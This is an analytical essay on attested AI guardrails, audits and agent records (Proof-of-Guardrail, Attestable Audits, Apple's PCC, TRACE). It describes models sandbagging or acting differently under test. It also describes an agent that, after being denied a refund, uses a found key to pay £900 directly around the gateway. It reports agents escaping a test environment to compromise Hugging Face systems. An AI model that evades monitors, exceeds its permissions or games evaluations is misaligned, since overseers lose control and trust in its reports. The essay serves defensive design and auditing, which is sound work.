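Jin and colleagues experimented with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and answer messages on its owner's behalf, using GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a classifier with eight billion parameters, labels messages as safe or unsafe. Loki, a fact-checking program, picks out the claims in a reply and searches the web for evidence.

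Jin and colleagues first simulated three attacks. Changing a line of the guardrail's code caused a measurement mismatch in all 10 trials, changing a random byte of the signed document invalidated the signature in all 100, and changing the reply caused a hash mismatch in all 100. Any correct use of hashes and signatures would give these results, so the trials show that the implementation works but add little to the security argument. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of test, in which a developer checks what happens when a component misbehaves, and says it would have caught many of the faults in WhatsApp's system. But Jin and colleagues report no attack from inside the enclave, where the private agent runs.

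The TEE made everything slower, mainly because of encryption and the relays that carry network traffic in and out.

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Reply, fact test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document added about 100 milliseconds. The times varied widely between messages, so the percentages are rough. Jin and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for a chatbot, and that seems right for Llama Guard, where the user waits about a second longer. With Loki the user waits about 23 seconds, mostly for the fact-checking itself, and would have waited 18 without the TEE.

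The server cost 19.2 cents an hour (about $140 a month), 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, which costs 1.04 cents an hour (about $8 a month). Nitro Enclaves need a larger machine because they keep the whole guardrail program in memory, including a Linux kernel. The difference might matter to a hobbyist but would hardly matter to a company selling financial advice. The increase would be smaller for a developer who already rents a larger server.

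### Unsafe messages with valid proofs

Jin and colleagues also measured how often the guardrails were right. On ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot messages, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, meaning that it caught 54 of every 100 unsafe items. In a deployed system, the other 46 would each come with a valid proof, because the genuine guardrail had examined them and let them through.

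The filter also flagged harmless content. Its precision for unsafe content was 0.59, so 41 of every 100 items it flagged were harmless. Loki caught 81 of every 100 false answers but also rejected 39 of every 100 true ones.

These figures allow a rough estimate of a valid proof's value to a user. The precision and recall imply that about 23 per cent of the test items were unsafe. About 13 per cent of the items that Llama Guard passed were unsafe. If only 1 per cent of an agent's messages were unsafe and the filter made errors at the same rates, about 0.5 per cent of the messages it passed would be unsafe. Proof that the filter ran therefore suggests that the risk of a message being unsafe is roughly half what it would otherwise be. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than most people would assume from the "Guardrail attested" label in Sahara AI's illustration.

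All of this assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the filter. The guardrail has to be open source for the measurement to mean anything to the user, so a dishonest developer can study it and build an agent whose harmful replies it tends to miss. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They therefore warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

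Openness weakens a fixed rule, such as Governable AI's steering limit, less than it weakens a learned classifier. A developer can't exceed the steering limit even after reading the rule. A classifier has blind spots that its designers haven't found, and its errors on ordinary messages don't reliably predict its errors on messages designed to exploit those blind spots.

Jin and colleagues propose that users demand proofs for guardrails that the research community recognises as best practice, based on shared benchmarks and tests by people trying to defeat them. They accept that few casual users will judge a guardrail for themselves. Demanding recognised guardrails would help against a developer who picks a weak filter, and a published failure rate under deliberate attack would be more useful to users than recall on ToxicChat. But dishonest developers would have the most reason to study the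 recognised guardrails, so the ratings would need regular renewal.

### A classifier outside the enclave

In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each message over the internet to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and acted on the label that came back. The attestation therefore covers the code that requests the label and acts on it, but not the eight-billion-parameter model that produces it. If the service replaced the classifier with a cheaper one, or with a program that labelled everything safe, m would stay the same and every proof would remain valid.

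Jin and colleagues acknowledge this. The public code specifies every outside service it calls, and they leave it to the user whether to trust those services. They add that the wrapper can check the service's certificate, so that nobody on the network can impersonate it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, that a trusted computer can guarantee that data came from a particular source, but not that the data is correct. Here, the certificate check would guarantee that the label came from OpenRouter without showing that Llama Guard produced it.

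Providers have a motive to substitute a compressed version of a model, which costs less to run, and customers usually can't get evidence of whether this has happened. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of technical options for governing AI systems in use, finds that none of the model services from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offers customers attested computation. It attributes this to a lack of integration, since the hardware is already in commercial use. It estimates that providers could offer attested computation within two to three years if a regulator required it.

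A developer who doesn't want to wait can run the classifier on protected hardware and measure its weights. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that does this for whole agents. The models run on an Nvidia H100, an AI processor with its own TEE, and the evidence includes a hash of the weights. A separate attested monitor compares each tool call with a policy drawn up for the user's request. The paper reports that attestation adds less than 1 per cent to the running time, but this is not comparable with the 25 to 38 per cent above, which is the whole overhead of moving into a TEE. A hash of the weights would stop a provider from swapping the classifier unnoticed, but it would not improve the classifier's recall of 0.54.

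Allen and colleagues also describe a method that needs no special hardware. The provider commits to a model's weights in advance, then commits to the internal values the model computes for each answer. The user checks a small random sample for consistency. The method adds milliseconds of work and can expose a substituted model, but nobody has yet secured it against a provider that fabricates the internal values.

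### An agent inside the enclave

The private agent is the largest unmeasured part of the system, and it runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If the agent can execute commands there, it may be able to interfere with the guardrail or request a signature for a reply that did not pass through the guardrail. The measurement would not change, because it was made before the agent was loaded. The TEE keeps Amazon's other customers and the developer's own server out of the enclave, but it does not separate the programs inside from one another. Microsoft's toolkit has the same weakness inside a shared process.

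In *ClawGuard*, a post announcing the prototype, Jin states explicitly that the assurance holds "assuming no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". This condition is hard for OpenClaw to meet, because people install the agent largely for its ability to run commands. Even an honest developer's agent might violate the condition if hidden instructions on a web page led it to run something harmful.

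Trail of Bits found a similar problem when it audited WhatsApp's system before launch. It was one of 28 problems, eight of them serious. The system loaded some settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run other code inside the TEE. That code could have recorded users' messages while every attestation succeeded. Meta now checks the settings strictly. Trail of Bits concludes that a system must either measure each thing it loads or treat it as hostile.

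Proof-of-Guardrail cannot give users a measurement of the agent that they could check without compromising the developer's privacy, so the wrapper has to treat the agent as hostile. Jin and colleagues propose letting the developer load only text, such as instructions for the model, and fixing any flaw in the wrapper that would let the agent bypass the guardrail. An agent made only of text can still request tools, but the wrapper decides whether to run them. This design is probably right for an adviser that answers questions, but an agent that has to write and run its own programs would need a second barrier within the enclave or a separate machine for those programs. The ClawGuard post lists stronger limits on execution as future work.

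### The five questions

1. Which code is loaded? The user can confirm the public wrapper, including the guardrail's code and settings. The private agent is outside the measurement by design. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 are outside it because they run elsewhere.
2. Did the check run? This is the question that Proof-of-Guardrail was designed for, and for a single reply it gives a better answer than a log that the developer keeps. The answer depends on an agent that cannot interfere and, if the user wants to know which question the reply belongs to, on a hash that includes it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate controls on agents, would also have a third party be able to find out which policy fired and who was responsible for the decision. The signed document contains neither.
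3. Did every action pass through it? The wrapper is the agent's only route to a language model, so the guardrail can examine every request to the model and every answer. It cannot follow a program that the agent has started. A proof also covers only the reply it comes with. In the demonstration users get one on request, and they have no evidence about the replies for which they did not ask.
4. Are the rules right? Anyone can read Loki's code or the wrapper's instructions to the agent, but reading Llama Guard's weights would tell them nothing. For a classifier the best available answer is a measured error rate, preferably under attack.
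5. Is the result acceptable? Jin and colleagues say plainly that a valid proof does not establish this. The ALICE adviser could run with its fact-checker switched on and still, under its private instructions, leave out every true fact that might put a customer off the shares.

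## Attestable Audits: tying a safety test result to the model that answers

A proof that a filter examined a reply gives the user no information about the model that wrote the reply. The user might want to know how that model did in a safety test, and whether the model answering now is the one that took it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check both without showing the user the model or the test.

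Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and an auditor has written 500 questions that try to get it to give dangerous advice. The company won't share the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the auditor could copy them, and the auditor won't share the questions because the company could train the model on them. At present, a contract is often the only protection for whichever side shares its secret. Schnabl and colleagues have both sides send their secrets, encrypted, into a TEE, which runs the test and releases only the result.

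### Prepare, audit and inference

In each of the proposal's three protocols, the TEE starts from a public software image, generates a fresh key pair, and attests the image and public key together. Anyone sending a secret first checks this attestation, then encrypts the secret so that only this TEE can read it.

The prepare protocol is optional. The provider sends the full model, M, to the TEE, which quantizes it by storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The compressed model, M_q, needs less memory. The TEE signs the hashes of both models as evidence that M_q came from M.

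In the audit protocol, the provider sends M_q to the TEE, and the auditor sends the audit code, AC, and the test data, AD. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the measurements. It then publishes only one overall result, R, which leaves the auditor's code little room to leak the weights.

In the inference protocol, a new TEE downloads the earlier attestations and the provider loads a model into it. If the model's hash does not match the one in the attestations, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back a reply with a signed document.

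| Protocol | What goes into the TEE | What the signed document ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | M | hash of M, hash of M_q |
| Audit | M_q, AC, AD | hash of M_q, hash of AC and AD, and R |
| Inference | M or M_q, and p | hash of the model, p, x and R |

Every document also contains the measurement of the TEE's image. The user can therefore trace a reply to the model's hash, and the hash to the audit and its result. If the company serves the full model, the user also needs the prepare document, which links M to M_q.

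The audit row follows the text of Schnabl and colleagues' paper, but their code listing leaves the audit result, R, out of the signed data and publishes it separately. An operator who relays the TEE's messages could then change a score of 60 to 95 without invalidating any signature. Adding R to the signed data would fix this.

The user also has to check which audit was run, because the company could write a test that gives every model full marks and obtain a genuine attestation for it. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and a regulator agree on AC and AD beforehand, so a user would need the regulator's list of approved audit hashes.

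### The public log

The documents go into a transparency log, so that every user can find the same ones. In the usual design, the log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so anyone who has the root can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries with about 20 hashes. Changing an old entry changes the root. A person who kept an earlier root can demand proof that the new log only adds to the old one. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, who would discover this only by comparing roots.

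A log can prevent people from quietly changing or removing an entry, but the company could still keep a bad result out of the log by blocking it as it leaves the TEE. It could then run the audit again. The auditor would notice, because each run needs a fresh upload of the questions, but a user would find only the results that reached the log.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a transparency log on a large scale. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced it in 2024, promises that nobody but the user can access the data. The user's device sends the key to a request only after it has checked the server. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) gives the condition for accepting a server B, with measurement m(B) and log L, as

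VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

The attestation must be valid and the measured release must be in the log. A server that meets both conditions is running an authorised release, but that release might not respect the user's privacy. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that the server has to read a request to answer it, and no cryptographic protocol can force it to delete the request afterwards. Deletion depends on the software, so somebody has to examine it.

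Apple makes this unusually easy. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a recent Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory can download the program files of each release, run them in a virtual machine, send test requests and modify the software. Apple has also published a security guide and, under a limited licence, the source code of some important components. It offers up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run any code with any permissions, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

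At least one researcher has found a serious flaw. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. An attacker with a privileged position in the network could write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting, and redirect usage data to an outside machine. ThreatCluster adds that prompts and answers did not leak, but that the exposed data, such as the length and timing of requests, could help identify users. A server running the flawed release would have met the condition above, since the release was authentic. Publishing the software helped only because someone examined it, and the Trusted Computing Group cautions that a log does not guarantee that anyone will.

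In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel hardware. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the program files for these servers too, and Google Cloud describes an open-source version of the software that runs beneath them. Apple keeps sole control over which software its devices accept. Attestation of the components that could leak user data must rest on at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat both. But as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out, users now also depend on more companies, firmware and supply chains. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

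PCC's log lists software that outsiders can download and inspect. Attestable Audits lets outsiders inspect the TEE's image but keeps the weights and the test questions secret. Users have to rely on the test score instead of inspecting the weights and questions, so the arrangement's value depends on how much they can learn from the score.

### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (short summaries) and ToxicChat. For comparison, they ran the same tests on two ordinary servers and on a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs large models.

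| Set-up | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Server with the same number of cores, 4-bit | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Server at the same hourly price, 4-bit | 48.6% | 1.7% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, 16-bit | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English. The first three rows show the same compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between them to randomness in how the model generates text. The GPU ran the uncompressed model with a different limit on input length. Part of the GPU's lead on MMLU comes from how replies were formatted. The enclave's accuracy rises to 57.4 per cent when replies that the scoring program could not read are excluded.

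The enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with a server that has the same number of cores and no enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). Adding the enclave multiplies that server's price by 2.2.

The enclave's slowness hardly matters for the audit itself. The median summary had 38 tokens, so 500 summaries come to about 19,000 tokens, which the enclave would produce in about three hours for $1.10. The slowness matters more for the inference protocol, because it slows every reply. A user would wait nearly two minutes for a 200-token answer that the GPU produces in one second.

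Nitro Enclaves cannot use a GPU, but some newer TEEs can. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that such hardware would reduce the overhead to about five times. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports attested tests of the same Llama model on an Nvidia H100 connected to a protected virtual machine. All 57 subjects of MMLU took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 without, an increase of 2.6 per cent. When limited memory kept the test data on disk, the times were 8.78 and 7.80 minutes, an increase of 12.6 per cent. (The paper's own figures of 2.46 and 11.24 per cent are shares of the total time.) Both runs used the hardware's confidential mode, so the comparison leaves out any slowdown from that mode. Even so, finishing the entire benchmark in about eight minutes suggests that the prototype was slow mainly because of Nitro Enclaves, not attested auditing itself.

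Model size is still a constraint. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing did not work across several GPUs, and Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that the model's weights fit in a single GPU's memory.

### What a genuine score predicts

Allen and colleagues distinguish whether a stated program really produced an output from whether the program does what people intended. An attested audit settles the first question for a past test, but users mostly care whether the program will do what people intended in the future.

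Twelve toxic replies to 500 prompts imply, at 95 per cent confidence, a true rate between about 1.2 and 4.2 per cent. Even with no toxic replies, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent, by the 3/n rule that applied to Mashin's random tests. As with those tests, the figures don't cover inputs that an attacker chooses. ToxicChat includes jailbreak attempts, messages designed to bypass a model's safety training, but they make up only about 1.8 per cent of it, so a random 500 prompts would contain about nine.

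The company may also serve the full model based on the compressed model's score. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit of M_q a valid approximation. In their tests, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies in 500, and the 4-bit version scored 56.2 per cent on MMLU against 57.5 for the 8-bit one, counting only readable answers. This is reasonable evidence that compression has little effect on average scores. But models with similar totals may fail on different prompts, and a dishonest provider might train a model whose harmful behaviour disappears when it is compressed. The prepare document would still be genuine in that case. It is safer to serve the exact version the auditor tested, which could be the full model if the audit uses confidential GPUs, at least at this size.

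A model can behave differently under test even if its weights stay the same. The prototype's MMLU prompts end with an instruction in capital letters to answer with only one letter, which few real users would write. A model that had learned to be careful only with exam-like text would pass, and its hash would be the same in the test and in use. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform during evaluations. This is especially dangerous in tests for hazardous abilities, where a low score counts as a pass.

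Keeping the questions secret prevents the company from training the model on the exact answers or studying how the auditor writes. The model may still detect that it is being tested, unless the auditor makes the questions look like ordinary use. The prototype's three benchmarks lack even the protection of secrecy. They are public, so a provider could have trained on them.

Agents add a further difficulty because their behaviour depends on much more than the weights. If the medicines company later gives its model new standing instructions and a tool for ordering prescriptions, the weights stay the same, so every reply still comes with the old score, even though the auditor tested only what the model writes. The protocols do not separately provide for the provider's instructions or a list of tools.

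A better design would hash the instructions, tools and settings along with the weights, and require a new audit when any of them changed. Bicakci does part of this for grant scoring. The signed record for each application covers the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the application, both as submitted and after a program has removed hidden text. Repeating the audit after every change would work for a scoring system that changes once a year, but a company that adjusts its agent every day would need either very cheap audits or a rule about which changes are too small to matter.

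### Attesting other properties of a model

A test score is only one of the facts about a model that a TEE can attest. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, run small measuring programs inside a TEE, each of which computes one property and signs the result. The properties include the make-up of the training data, the training run that produced the model, its accuracy and its fairness. One fairness measure is

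|P(output = 0 | group A) − P(output = 0 | group B)|

If 0 means that a bank refuses a loan, and a model refuses 30 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women, the measure is the difference, 0.06. The experiments used small classifiers with at most about 15 million parameters.

PAL*M extends the method to large language models, where the training data is often too big for protected memory. The data stays on a disk that the operator controls, so the operator could present honest records for hashing and different ones for training. The TEE therefore has to hash each record at the moment it uses it. But training usually takes records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different value each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead, using arithmetic modulo a large prime:

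h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so each record is hashed together with its position in the dataset. If an operator swaps two records, the result changes. The process takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. It made a training run of GPT-2, a small language model, about 6 per cent longer. Calculating simple statistics about the same data took 74 per cent longer, because that calculation is so quick to begin with.

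PAL*M can also attest a chat session. Its evidence covers the earlier turns of the conversation and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Both affect the reply. Measuring the Llama model takes about 27 seconds, which tripled the time for a short inference task but added only 13 per cent to a session of 50 prompts.

A user can combine such attestations to show that a reply came from a model that has a known score and was fine-tuned by the provider on known data. Benchmark scores are less reliable if the model was trained on the test questions. A TEE that held both the training data and the auditor's secret questions could check for overlap and publish only the result. Neither paper reports such a test, but both frameworks let developers add new measurements.

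All of these attestations cover computations that have already happened. A TEE cannot compute whether a test set is suitable for its purpose, and Duddu and colleagues leave such judgements to certificates from outside bodies.

### The five questions

1. Which code is loaded? The answer covers the model's weights as well as the software around them, which Proof-of-Guardrail's does not. It relies on the maker of the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocols on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. The drawback is that a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights or the questions.
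2. Did the check run? The log contains evidence that the test ran on this model, provided that the signed data includes R. If researchers later break the TEE that ran it, the old entry will remain in the log, and somebody will have to mark it as doubtful or repeat the audit. Nothing checks the individual reply.
3. Did every action pass through it? An audit doesn't stand between the model and the world, so it cannot block anything. The company can also run the same model outside the TEE, and a user is protected only by refusing replies that come without a signed document.
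4. Are the rules right? The auditor and the regulator decide what to test and what counts as a pass. The user has only the hash of a secret test and has to trust their judgement.
5. Is the result acceptable? The score is an estimate for prompts like those in the test, and any single reply may be harmful. But a user who receives dangerous advice about a medicine also receives a signed record of the question, the answer, the model and its score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the user could take this record to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

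## TRACE: signed records of what an agent ran and which rules applied

Attestable Audits gives a user a signed record of one question and one answer. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed standard format for recording which tools an agent called, under which rules and on what kind of machine. A program inside a TEE signs each record, so a customer or regulator who later reads it need not rely on the word of the company that ran the agent.

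OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, introduced TRACE in June 2026 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in August. The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as co-developers, although TII (2026) lists Microsoft only as a supporter. According to OPAQUE (2026), the project's leader is Imran Siddique, who created the Agent Governance Toolkit. That toolkit keeps its log inside the process it governs, a weakness that TRACE is partly meant to address.

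### The fields of a record

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page on the public index of Python packages, has a sample record for an agent that processes payments. Besides the format's version and the time of issue, it contains these fields:

| Field | Sample content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | payments-processor, production | which agent |
| `model` | name, version, hash of weights | which model it used |
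| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP, a measurement | which kind of TEE, and what it loaded |
| `policy` | hash of the rules, "enforce" | which rules applied, and whether they could block |
| `data_class` | "confidential" | how sensitive the data was |
| `tool_transcript` | a hash, 3 calls | which tools the agent called |
| `build_provenance` | build service, hash | where the software came from |
| `appraisal` | a verifier, "affirming" | the result of checking the attestation |
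| `transparency` | a web address | the entry in a public log |
| `cnf` | a public key | the key for checking the signature |

Only some of the fields can be independently verified, although the page describes them all as verifiable. An auditor can compare the hash of the rules with the hash of the approved version. But somebody chose the label "confidential", and the signature would be just as valid if the operator had labelled a customer list "public". The sample also gives a hash of a Claude model's weights, but customers use Claude over the internet and never receive the weights. They can record only the name and version that the provider reports.

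The sample also has a simpler fault. Its issue date is 23 June 2025, but its log entry is dated 23 June 2026, so an auditor who compared the dates would have to query the record.

### The standards it joins

TRACE mostly defines how to combine existing standards. It takes its roles from RATS, the attestation architecture from the first section. The machine that runs the checks is the attester, and the auditor is the relying party.

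TRACE records use the Entity Attestation Token format (EAT, RFC 9711), a signed list of claims about a device or program. A claim is a name with a value, such as "platform: amd-sev-snp". EAT allows many claims and encodings, so each group of users writes a profile that specifies the ones it needs. For example, the Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* uses a compact binary encoding for data-centre hardware, while TRACE records are readable text. Software written for one profile may not be able to read the other, so the first field of each TRACE record identifies its profile.

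SCITT, a draft architecture for public append-only logs, covers the `transparency` field. The `appraisal` field follows the format in the IETF's *Attestation Results* (2023) for reporting a verifier's assessment of a machine. An auditor shouldn't accept an "affirming" result without the verifier's own evidence, because a compromised attester could also write "affirming" in the field.

### One refund through Confidential MCP

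The first reference implementation, Confidential MCP, produces these records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, and Confidential MCP is a gateway on that connection. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds and has a rule against refunds above £500, but a customer persuades the agent to refund £900. *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the project's guide, describes a process that would apply here as follows.

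1. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway hashes its installed code, its rules and its settings. The hardware signs a report that contains the result.
2. The agent sends the gateway a request to use the refund tool, with the order number and the amount.
3. The gateway's rule engine, which also runs inside the TEE, compares the request with the shop's rules. It can allow the call, deny it or redact part of it.
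4. The engine denies the refund. The gateway returns an error to the agent and sends nothing to the payment company.
5. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a log whose entries are linked by hashes.
6. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record that includes the latest hash, using a private key that never leaves the TEE.

Step 6 fixes the weakness in Mashin's log. The shop could still change an entry and recalculate the later hashes, but it could not sign the result.

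Step 4 depends on the gateway's mode. In the default mode, "enforcing", the gateway blocks the refund. In "advisory" mode it logs the denial but allows the refund, and in "silent" mode it evaluates the rules without blocking or logging anything. The guide's quick-start file selects advisory mode to make the first trials easier. If a shop copied that file onto its live server, its agent could break the rules and the records would still be valid.

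Step 1 has a subtler problem because the gateway measures itself. On AMD and Intel hardware, it puts its hash in a part of the report that software fills in, and the processor signs whatever is there. The auditor therefore also needs the hardware's own measurement from launch, and confirmation that it covers the gateway or the software that loads it. The current guide says only that the gateway measures its rules before the first tool call. An earlier version of the guide, PyPI's *cMCP* (2026), claimed that no code runs before this measurement, which cannot be right because the gateway is itself code.

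### What the auditor has to check

The auditor has to check the signature with the public key in the record. Anyone can make a key pair, so the auditor also has to confirm from the hardware's report that a genuine TEE attested that key. The measurement, the rules and the catalogue of permitted tools must then match the approved values. The auditor also has to read the enforcement mode, check the age of the attestation (the gateway accepts one for 24 hours by default) and test whether the log's hashes are consistent.

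A program that comes with the gateway does much of this offline. Its listed options let the auditor supply a maximum age and the expected hashes of the rules and the catalogue. They don't include an expected launch measurement, so the auditor may have to check that separately.

The guide rates a TPM as medium assurance and the AMD and Intel TEEs as high. But outside Azure's confidential machines, the automatic setting checks for a TPM first and uses it if found, so a server with both a TPM and a TEE would get the weaker protection unless the shop chose otherwise. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) reported in July that the developers had tested the verifier on genuine AMD and Intel evidence but had not yet tested the TPM path in the same way. The gateway can also run in a software mode for trials, which signs records without hardware backing.

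The guide describes a TEE as sealed "even from the machine's owner", but Siddique is more careful and does not claim protection against an attacker with physical access to the machine. He cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with a device costing less than $1,000. A record from a cloud company's building therefore deserves more weight than one from the shop's own premises, as long as the shop and the cloud company are not colluding.

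### What Agent Manifest adds

A TRACE record describes a session. Agent Manifest, from the same project, describes the agent that the operator approved beforehand. PyPI's *Agent Manifest SDK* lists ten items that a manifest can bind together under one signature:

- the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions;
- the rules;
- the tools and their descriptions;
- the model;
- the documents that the agent can search;
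- its approved memory;
- the log of its decisions;
- the chain of people and agents that delegated the task to it;
- the origin of its software;
- the approvals that people gave.

This covers much of what Attestable Audits leaves out, since an agent with new instructions or a new tool would no longer match its manifest. The manifest also has an expiry date, and the operator can revoke it.

When it launched the format in June, OPAQUE (2026) claimed that an altered agent can no longer pass for an approved one. This is true only if something trustworthy computes the hashes of the running agent. In the project's example, whoever calls the checking function supplies those hashes. A dishonest operator could supply the hash of the approved prompt, run a different prompt, and still get the result "valid". The comparison has to happen inside the TEE, on the prompt the program is about to use.

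Some of the ten items also change often. If the shop adds a page to its returns policy, the hash of the agent's documents changes, and somebody has to approve the new version. The agent's memory changes with every conversation. The format therefore puts a time limit on each approved memory state, but a shop that renews its approvals every morning without checking what changed gets little protection.

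### Three calls and two entries

In the shop example, the gateway is now in enforcing mode. The agent looks up the order and asks for the £900 refund, which the gateway denies. The agent can also run Python programs, and it finds the payment company's access key in an old settings file. It writes a short program that contacts the payment company directly.

| Call | Route | Entry in the record | Money paid |
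|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | gateway | redacted (card number removed) | none |
| Refund £900 | gateway | denied | none |
| Refund £900, from a program | direct connection | no entry | £900 |

The call count in the record is two. The record's signature is valid, the rules are the approved ones, and every decision in it is correct. An auditor with only the record would conclude that the limit had worked.

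The auditor would find the missing payment by comparing the record with the payment company's statement, which lists a £900 refund that matches no permitted call. Such comparisons work well for money because the other party keeps its own accounts. They are much less useful if the program copies the customer list to a stranger's server, because the auditor can't expect the server's owner to provide a record of the transfer.

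The shop would do better to make the third call impossible by keeping the payment company's key inside the gateway and blocking every other outgoing connection, as AAGATE's network rules do. The absence of an entry is then evidence that no payment took place. But this evidence depends on how the keys and network are set up, which an auditor has to inspect separately. The project's guide lists an experimental Linux sandbox for confining agents, along with tests of ways around it, so the developers are aware of the gap.

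Whole records can also go missing. The gateway produces one record per session by default, and the version of MCP released in July 2026 lets any request go to any copy of a server. A busy shop might run four gateways but hand over genuine records from only three. Siddique reported in July that work to put every record in a public log was still under way. Even with a log, the shop could withhold a record. If each gateway numbered its records with a counter that the shop couldn't reset, a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing record, but the auditor would still need to know how many gateways there were.

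In the current version, each entry contains only the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. Leaving out the amount and the recipient protects customers' privacy, but an auditor can't tell from the entry whether a permitted refund was for £5 or £499. The entry also doesn't prove that the refund happened, because the payment company's server is outside the TEE. Covering the server's response is future work.

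In this setup, the gateway blocks forbidden actions. The record normally appears at the end of the session, after the money has gone, so it can help with prevention only if somebody refuses to proceed without it. Siddique describes such an arrangement in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A model company encrypts its weights, and a key service releases the key only to a server whose attestation matches an approved measurement. In a software trial with simulated evidence, the service released the key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. A payment company could similarly refuse any refund request without evidence of an approved gateway, and the agent's Python program would then have failed.

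### The Hugging Face incident

OPAQUE promotes TRACE by citing an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did.

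A TRACE record from a gateway in the test environment could have shown which rules were loaded, which model was running and whether the gateway was blocking calls or only logging them. Investigators could have used it to check OpenAI's account of which safeguards it had reduced, without relying on OpenAI's own logs.

The argument is weaker on what the agents did. OPAQUE writes that the agents found "an unexpected path" out of the environment, but designers put gateways on the paths they expect. Any action that went around the gateway would have left no entry, and the records would still have been valid. If part of the route did pass through the gateway, the record would contain those calls, probably marked as allowed, and each might have looked harmless on its own. For the rest, investigators would have needed network records and Hugging Face's own logs. TRACE can prove what the agents asked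 the gateway to do, which is less than OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, claims when he says it makes it possible to "prove what they actually did".

Such records might still have helped during the incident if the gateway had issued one for every call and somebody had compared them with live network traffic. Traffic with no matching record would have been a reason to stop the test. But that comparison requires a second monitor that covers the whole network, and the second monitor would have raised the alarm.

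### Downloads, rivals and later versions

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in its first ten weeks. Downloads are a poor measure of use because software teams often have automatic tests that reinstall every package each time someone changes the code. A team whose tests run 20 times a day would account for 1,400 downloads in ten weeks, so fewer than 100 such teams could produce the entire figure without using TRACE in a live product. OPAQUE mentions work with large financial and software companies but doesn't name them.

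Independent implementations would be better evidence, because two groups that build from the same text soon discover where it is ambiguous. The gateway, verifier and public registry that the project lists are all its own. Siddique writes that an open format becomes a standard only when more than one party relies on it. His related format for model weights passed 91 tests, which he describes as a self-test, distinct from independent certification, and the same caution should apply to TRACE.

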